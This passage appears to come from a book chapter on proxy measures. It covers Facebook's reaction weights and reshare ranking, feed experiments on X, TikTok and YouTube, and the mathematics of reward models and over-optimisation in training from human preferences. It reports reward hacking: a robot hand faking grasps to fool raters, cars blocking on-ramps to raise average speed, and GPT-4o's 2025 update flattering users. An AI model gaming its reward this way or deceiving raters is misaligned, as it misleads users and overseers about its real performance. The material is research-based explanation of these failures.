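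That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. The BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. This shift is an example of adversarial Goodhart, in which other people change what they do to score well on the measure. The researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

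The complaints do not prove how much the change altered the platform, because publishers were losing traffic and had reason to blame Facebook, and politicians may prefer blaming an algorithm to admitting that they chose to attack their opponents. But the complaints were consistent with Facebook's user surveys from the summer of 2018, in which many people said that the quality of their feeds had fallen.

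The change had some of the intended effects. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. The change also slowed the decline in comments. But Facebook's researchers concluded that the harm from the extra weight on reshares and comments outweighed the benefits of the rest of the change.

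Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the researchers' complaint that the change had made Facebook an angrier place.

### The weight of an angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its feed ranking counted each of these reactions as five likes. Choosing an emoji took an extra step, so the company treated it as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression (Nieman Lab, 2021).

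An angry reaction can mean that a post is important, or that the user never wants to see anything like it again. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use it to show dislike, although this would lead Facebook to show them similar posts more often (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, their Washington Post investigation, uses internal documents to trace the weight Facebook gave the reaction.

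In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to that of four likes. The next year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. In 2020 the company cut the weight of all emoji reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it reduced the weight of angry to zero and raised love and sad to two. In the example above, the article would still have ranked above the photograph at a weight of four, but below it at one and a half.

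The company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after the cut to zero. Users were just as active as before.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singled out anger, even though all five reactions had the same weight and the harm was unintended. The totals support this objection. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so at equal weights love added about 26 times as many points. But angry reactions were concentrated on harmful posts, so they could still push those posts much higher in the feed.

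Setting the weight for angry reactions to zero doesn't remove anger from the ranking, because angry people also write comments. Before the 2020 changes, even a comment with only a full stop was worth 15 likes. If the article in the example had a 3% chance of a comment instead of 1%, it would score 0.49 without any points for angry reactions and still rank above the photograph.

Facebook also tried to limit harmful posts by halving their scores. This worked for an ordinary post with a few hundred points, but according to the documents, a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed.

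### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one to measure what ranking itself adds, since people who choose to follow angry accounts will see angry posts in any feed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

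The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings vary.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
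| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |

If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The difference was larger among political tweets, at 0.75 standard deviations. The researchers got similar results when the language model GPT-4, rather than readers, rated the tweets' content.

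Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets Twitter picked for them, but they liked its political picks less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore did well on revealed preferences (inferred from behaviour), but for political tweets it did badly on stated preferences (what people report when asked).

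These differences come from a few minutes of reading by a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. They don't show that the ranking had a lasting effect on anyone's political attitudes.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each person, they scored roughly 20 tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed.

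However, most of the improvement came from removing tweets from the other political side. The new feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many attacks on the other side. Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted made their feeds more pleasant but may have made them more one-sided.

A small change seemed to help. When tweets had equal scores, the researchers ranked those without hostility first instead of ordering them at random. This greatly reduced hostility and did not increase the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The change worked by adding a judgement that users had not provided about what is good for public debate.

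The side effect may also depend on the kind of group. In a Facebook study that Milli and colleagues discuss, engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preferences showed them fewer. A real platform could also choose from far more than 20 tweets, including polite ones from the other side.

### Whether users can correct their own feeds

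Most platforms have buttons for rejecting unwanted posts. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none.

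Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had already rejected. The table combines Mozilla's results with the rates Tubefilter (2022) reported. The rates come from pairs of videos with a high risk of being similar, so they don't measure the share of all recommendations that were bad.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad-recommendation rate | Share of bad recommendations prevented |
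|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

YouTube replied that its controls apply to a particular video or channel and don't block a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. This explains some of the result, but someone who rejects a video probably expects to see fewer like it.

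Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for the "Not interested" button. Their simulated users each watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then repeatedly used one method to try to remove that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's homepage recommendations. No method made much difference to the recommendations shown beside a video.

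Both studies date from around 2022, so changes at YouTube probably don't explain the gap between 11% and 88%. The simulated users pressed the button whenever the topic appeared on the homepage and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers may have rejected one video and then watched another like it. The button seems to work for someone persistent enough, but most people are unlikely to use it that way. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% didn't know the button existed.

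More recent evidence comes from TikTok, which relies heavily on how long people watch each video. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created accounts that showed an interest in cooking, then copied their viewing histories to new accounts so they could test different reactions from the same starting point. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped every video and 4.75% for accounts that marked cooking videos "Not Interested". Using that button cut cooking videos by 84% compared with continuing to watch them, but users have to long-press a video or open the "Share" menu to find it.

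The effect didn't always last. In a longer experiment on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then began watching it again. Among accounts that had rejected the topic by skipping, it clearly returned in all five runs for cooking, four for fitness and two for sports betting. It returned less often among accounts that had used the button.

When someone watches videos on a topic they had decided to avoid, TikTok could reasonably take this as a sign that they have changed their mind. But a person trying to stop gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment, and the feed may then give that more weight than their earlier decision.

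### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers can now change a feed without the company's help. In an experiment reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X during the 2024 American election campaign. They used a language model to check political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and marked posts that contained at least four.

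The experiment ran for ten days with 1,256 people, and the researchers changed the feeds only in the last seven days. One group saw far fewer of the marked posts than its control group, and another saw more. The researchers did not remove any posts from the feeds. One of them, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University that this was because of concerns about censorship.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Piccardi and colleagues found that ratings rose by 2.11 degrees in the group that saw fewer marked posts and fell by 2.48 degrees in the group that saw more. The first estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. While people were using X, seeing fewer of these posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4, but a survey after the experiment showed no lasting effect on emotions.

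The changes made the feed much less hostile but had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. A larger experiment might find a small effect.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on 9,386 people for up to six months. Some rankings favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts, while others added reliable news or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit, but only on computers, so participants' phone feeds stayed the same.

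Averaged across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, which is not obviously an improvement. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Outsiders should not have been able to increase the time people spent on X if its ranking were already the best possible one for keeping them there.

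An index of users' reported experiences on social media fell slightly, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the ranking that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Adding news reduced polarization by 0.044 SD but had no significant effect on knowledge of the news, which it was designed to improve. The most promising ranking, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced polarization by 0.042 SD without a significant fall in reported experience.

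These effects are small, and polarization is a proxy for the health of a democracy. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in support for political violence or in empathy for the other side. They argue that the effects would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because publishers would then have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, since publishers did respond to Facebook's 2018 weights, but they could also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards.

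Another possible correction is to switch the ranking off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The switch had no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

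Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move people's views back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed had led people to follow more conservative activists, and that they kept following them after the switch. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the ranked feed can still affect what they see after they stop using it.

### Why a company may keep the proxy

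Clicks and survey answers are both imperfect measures of what people want to see. People click out of curiosity, habit or anger, and a long look at a car crash doesn't mean they want to see another. But behaviour can reveal interests that people forget or would rather not admit. In surveys, they may describe the person they would like to be, or reject every opinion they disagree with. Few people answer surveys, whereas every visit produces more click data. Companies that train chat models on thumbs-up ratings or on people's choices between answers have similar problems.

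A platform could combine the two and check the result against other measures, such as whether people are glad months later that they used it. How it responds to the findings depends partly on money. In 2020, Facebook's parent company made nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue by selling users' attention to advertisers.

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company was already making this change for political and health information, where early tests had reduced false content. According to Stepanov's notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, the measure that had caused the problem, so Facebook was now using that measure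 to decide which corrections were acceptable. British police chiefs had similarly judged a fairer threshold by the number of leads it produced.

Engagement and users' interests overlap, since people may leave an app that makes them miserable. But they may take years to leave, while a company can measure a drop in comments within days, and much of the harm from a hostile feed falls on people who don't use it. The company therefore has a strong reason to avoid even a small loss of engagement.

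Some delays had causes other than money. In 2019 Facebook rejected a worldwide plan to give some emoji reactions less weight because, as one employee later wrote, "the voice of caution won out" against treating emotions differently. When the company stopped counting angry reactions the following year, it found no loss of activity to offset the benefits.

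## Learning an objective from people's comparisons

Social media companies infer what people want from clicks, but people click for many reasons. Developers can also show someone two results and ask which is better. People can often answer this even if they couldn't write down what makes a result good. The method replaces a measure that a developer picked, such as spending or arrests, with one learned from human judgement. But the learned measure can only reflect what the people judging could see.

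### From choices to a score

Training usually has five steps:

1. The system produces two outputs for the same task, such as two answers to a question.
2. A person says which one is better.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a preference model, or reward model, which gives every output a score called a reward.
4. They train the system by trial and error to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.
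5. They collect comparisons of the system's new outputs and retrain the reward model.

The third step generally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952. If outputs A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted chance that a person picks A over B depends only on the gap between their rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 88% if A's is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. If the model gives A a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when they pick B, so choices the model considered unlikely add more to the loss.

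In the fourth step, developers maximise

average reward − λ · KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from where it started. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the system produces outputs it used to produce rarely. A larger λ keeps the system closer to its original behaviour.

### A backflip and a robot hand

Researchers had trained simple systems on comparisons before, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could teach much more complex behaviour. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better clip. A typical choice took three to five seconds. With 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward.

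The method was most useful where no reward formula existed. People can easily recognise a good backflip, for example, but it would have been hard to write a formula for one. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour.

Learning from comparisons didn't always work. In the game Q\*bert, the system never learned to beat the first level from human choices, possibly because such short clips are confusing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a more worrying failure, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera. People preferred these clips because they looked like successful grasps.

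More comparisons of the same kind would have made this worse, because people would have kept choosing the fake grasp. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge what the hand was doing. Users of chat models can make a similar mistake when they reward an answer for being pleasant, as OpenAI found with a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses mathematically how training works when raters see only part of what happens. Training then favours whatever looks best to them. If that differs from what is best, the system must make its results look better than they are, give up some real performance to make a good impression, or do both.

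### Why comparisons must be fresh

Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens if people give all their feedback at the start of training. In the game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. People had compared only examples of its early, poor play, which left out much of what matters once the system improves.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can happen. A system has three possible answers to a question. Two are common, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare and has a quality of only 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that raises its reward. The reward model gives the three answers rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. The reward model still looks good on the system's original answers,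 where reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88.

The next table adds a penalty to this example and calculates the best behaviour for each value of λ.

| Penalty weight λ | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.86 |
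| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

As the penalty weakens, the reward keeps rising, while quality rises and then falls, a pattern called over-optimisation. At first the system learns to avoid the middling answer, which improves quality. After that it can only increase its reward by giving the worst answer more often.

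New comparisons can correct this. Before training, only about 4% of random pairs would include the worst answer, so the reward model has little chance to learn that people dislike it. After training with λ at 0.01, about 41% of pairs would include it. The correction depends on people being able to tell that the answer is bad, which they couldn't do with the robot hand.

### Measuring over-optimisation

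Measuring this effect in a real language model would take an enormous number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. The model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always chose the one with the higher gold reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, used them to optimise a language model's answers, and measured how the gold reward changed.

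They optimised with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described above, and with best-of-n, which takes the answer that the small reward model scores highest out of n written by the language model. Best-of-n has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

If d is the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

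Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimising and β describes how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. The peak of the best-of-n curve follows from a little algebra:

1. The curve is αd − βd², so its slope is α − 2βd.
2. The slope is zero at d = α/2β, which is the peak.
3. The gold reward there is α²/4β.
4. The gold reward falls back to its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far out.

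For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25. That corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers than that would make the chosen one worse on average.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy reward, 0.23, and its gold reward was 0.48. Among 100, the highest proxy reward, 0.90, went to a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which had a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it went to an answer about potholes. That answer had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, although most people would surely prefer the sponge.

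The gold reward is therefore a proxy too. The experiment measures how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not any difference between the labels and what people want, so it would have counted the robot hand's fake grasp as a success.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. The popular KL penalty stopped the language model from moving too far, but the gold reward at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty, so stopping the training early would have worked as well. The researchers warn that their finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

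### What later studies found

Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

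Repeated rounds of comparisons help, but less each time. If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd · log k. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared.

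Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a larger set of comparisons can achieve. They repeated the earlier design with a much larger gold model of 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%, and doubling the number again would add less than 3%. For the smallest reward models, a formula using log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Either way, the returns diminish quickly. The formula also implies that developers should let a system move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons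 grows.

All these experiments test for a fall in overall quality, but a developer who tracks only average scores might miss a specific fault. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained on a reward model that watched them became more successful at their task, but one kind of failure became more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

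Developers can also audit a model during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) added checks by a gold model to the training reward and varied how often they happened and how severe the consequences were. Frequent audits reduced the part of a language model's reward that was not matched by real quality. A real developer has no gold model, so people or another source of truth would have to provide the checks. A second reward model may not be enough, because models pretrained on the same text tend to make similar mistakes.

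### When the proxy leaves something out

Mathematical results can show when feedback is guaranteed to help, but only under specific assumptions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things that compete for a limited resource, and a machine whose proxy counts only some of them. If the machine settles on a final state, everything the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum, because until then the machine can take more from it to improve what the proxy counts.

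They use a social media feed as an example. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the community's well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement quality both start at 2, the other two start at 6.8, and none can fall below zero:

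1. At the start, the total value is about 17.6 and the proxy is 4.
2. As the machine shifts resources, all four reach 5. The total is now 20, the highest possible, and the proxy is 10.
3. The machine continues until revenue and engagement quality are both 7.1 and the other two are zero. The proxy has risen to 14.1, but so has everything else gone, and the total is 14.1 as well.

In this example the loss is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as you like if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or bad for the person. The second is that something the proxy leaves out can fall far enough.

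Updating the proxy can prevent this. At each step, the person builds the proxy from the things that would currently benefit them most per unit of resource, and updates it before the machine has changed the world much. In the example, revenue and engagement quality are the right choice at first, but the person should stop the machine when all four reach 5. The proof that every step helps assumes that the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. It also assumes that the person knows what matters most at each moment and can always change the proxy or switch the machine off. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

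These assumptions are hard to meet. Facebook could change its ranking weights at any time, but it judged the changes partly by the measure that had caused the problem.

### Proxies that work only for familiar behaviour

A designer usually picks a proxy because it tracks the goal in situations they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this to define over-optimisation. A proxy is over-optimised when it correlates with the true goal under some ordinary "base" behaviour, but optimising it achieves the true goal less well than the base behaviour did.

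In one simulation, a few self-driving cars tried to improve traffic that consisted mostly of human drivers. The goal was to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy was average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

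The researchers prove a guarantee for systems that stay close enough to the base behaviour. Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal under the base behaviour, and measure improvements in standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here χ² is another measure of how far behaviour has moved, and it penalises unfamiliar situations more heavily than KL does. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, performance on the true goal must have improved by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375. If χ² is 9, the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.375, so performance on the true goal may have got worse.

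The guarantee requires the system never to do anything the base behaviour never does. It also requires an estimate of r, which is hard to get without some measurement of the true goal.

A penalty based on this theory worked well in practice. In the traffic simulation, where higher scores are better, the base behaviour scored −2.28, training on the proxy alone lowered the score to −57.38, and training with the new penalty raised it to −1.15. For a language model, the gold reward started at 16.37 and fell to 9.16 without any penalty. It rose to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty and to 16.94 with the χ² penalty. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between training runs.

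How well a penalty works depends on what it compares. Penalties on chat models usually compare individual actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a program that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base behaviour by that standard, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual glucose levels prevented this.

### When a few errors are enormous

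A penalty for changing a system's behaviour too much can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is "heavy-tailed", meaning that extreme values are rare but not extremely rare, a system can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no change in behaviour and no gain in quality.

For example, suppose that one answer in 100 million gets a reward of a million by mistake. If the system learns to give such an answer once in every 10,000 answers, its average reward rises by about 100. The KL is only about 0.0008, less than a two-hundredth of the KL for picking the better of two answers. The penalty would barely change, and most users wouldn't notice a difference, since the other 9,999 answers are as good or bad as before.

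This problem does not arise if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Quality then rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty, provided answer quality has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that their rewards appeared light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would score very highly. The best strings they found were so unlikely that using them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Better search methods might find strings that exploit the reward model more effectively.

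This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which quality fell even though rewards are apparently light-tailed. The errors probably aren't independent of quality. An answer that a reward model greatly overrates, like the one about tornadoes, is often bad. Real chat models are therefore less protected than the theory seems to imply, and the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on preferences has worked as well as it has.

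### Raters who disagree for reasons nobody recorded

This section has so far assumed that everyone has the same preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when people's choices depend on information the reward model lacks, such as who is choosing. They call this information hidden context.

The main example is an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Its developers ask customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out. This saves the majority a little time, but poorer students may lose their chance to afford college.

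Suppose that 80% of students lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points:

1. The average effect of including it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2, so the assistant should include it.
2. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.
3. With these comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives leaving it out a reward that is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher.

If poorer students gained only 2 points, the average effect would be −0.4 and the assistant should leave the information out. But the comparisons would be the same, because they show only which option each person prefers, not how much they care.

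With more than two options, the reward model ranks each one by its average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method in which candidates get points for their place on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data and random pairs of options. Like voters under the Borda count, raters may gain by misreporting their preferences.

When people disagree, their comparisons can still recover the correct order of the options if opinions vary around the average in the same random way for every option. In general, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone, however many there are. Asking people how strongly they feel would add the missing information, but it could be dangerous because it would also give people with extreme views more influence.

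Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. An ordinary reward model trained on all of it preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a chat model into misbehaving. A cautious version of their model, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, did so for 13.4%. It was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at recognising helpful answers, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

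### Asking people to compare patrol maps

Learning from comparisons suits chat models fairly well, because the person who judges an answer can read all of it. Public systems, such as those used for policing and face searches, are different, but the argument below about them is based on reasoning from the earlier cases, not on experiments with raters.

Suppose a police department trained its patrol software on people's choices between two maps. The department could ask officers, but they mostly know about crime they found or somebody reported, which is already in the records. Residents know about some unreported crime on their own streets, but they can't judge a map of the whole city. In Bogotá, the software sent too few patrols to districts where victims rarely called the police. Victims can tell an interviewer what happened to them, but a choice between two maps doesn't record it. A survey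 of victims would be more useful than any number of comparisons.

The department could instead show people what happened after each map was used, but this has the same problem as the robot hand. Raters would give the same reward whether a street had no recorded crime because it was safe, because the patrol deterred burglars, or because victims did not report crimes.

They might also give some credit for arrests, which are a means to safety. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can lead to very bad results. In its example, reaching the goal brings a large reward, M, but the system must then wait a long time before it can try again. A faulty proxy also gives M/20 for every moment the system spends in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. The system gets the most reward by staying in that state forever. Patrol software with a similar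 fault could keep choosing places where arrests are easy, even if those arrests make nobody safer.

Disagreement among people would also be a problem. If a map made 85% of a city's residents feel slightly safer but led to frequent searches of the other 15%, most people would choose it, and the reward model would not learn how much the searches matter to the people searched.

A penalty for moving away from current behaviour would prevent bizarre maps, but it would also preserve the existing pattern of patrols, which may itself need correcting. New comparisons might not fix this, because what people see would depend partly on where officers had already gone. The same problem affects any model retrained on data it has influenced.

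### Asking people to compare faces

In face searches, the trained operators who check the results could compare two candidates and choose the one who looks more like the person in the police's picture. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to give high scores to convincing lookalikes, because the operators would be judging resemblance, which the software already estimates, rather than establishing whether two pictures show the same person. When police wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury, the investigating officer had compared the pictures and agreed with the software.

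Developers can do this part of the task without preferences, by using photographs of people whose identities they know. The National Physical Laboratory used such photographs when it tested the British software. The labels record who each person is, which the operators can't see.

Preferences are more relevant to the threshold, because we can't determine from photographs how many missed suspects are as bad as one false match. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have led to 16 more misses in every 1,000 searches for people in the database. It would also have prevented 87 wrong results in every 1,000 searches for Black women who weren't in the database.

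People could reasonably weigh one effect against the other, and the police would learn something from their answers that isn't in the test results. But the answers would depend on who was asked. Police chiefs chose the lower threshold in 2024 because forces wanted more leads. A random sample of the public would include few Black women, so most people in it would face almost no risk from the lower threshold. If the police combined everyone's choices into one score, they could repeat the mistake of the college assistant.

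Reporting each group's answers separately would show the disagreement. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give the people who face most of the false matches, and collecting more comparisons can't settle that.

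## The ChatGPT update that learned to flatter

People can read a chat model's whole answer before they rate it, but they may like it because it flatters them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version praised users and agreed with them too much, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Users' ratings had probably contributed to the problem. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, partly because users complained about the flattery.

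### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published a short account of the incident on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The longer account explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, which reflect things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations.

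Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an invented example of how small changes can add up this way, someone asks the model about a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the plan.

| Answer | Main reward | Reward from ratings |
|---|---|---|
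| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the reward is 0.8 − 0.3w for the honest answer and 0.6 + 0.3w for the flattering one.

1. One change sets w to 15%. The honest answer still wins, by 0.755 to 0.645.
2. Two more changes of the same size bring w to 45%. The flattering answer now wins, by 0.735 to 0.665.

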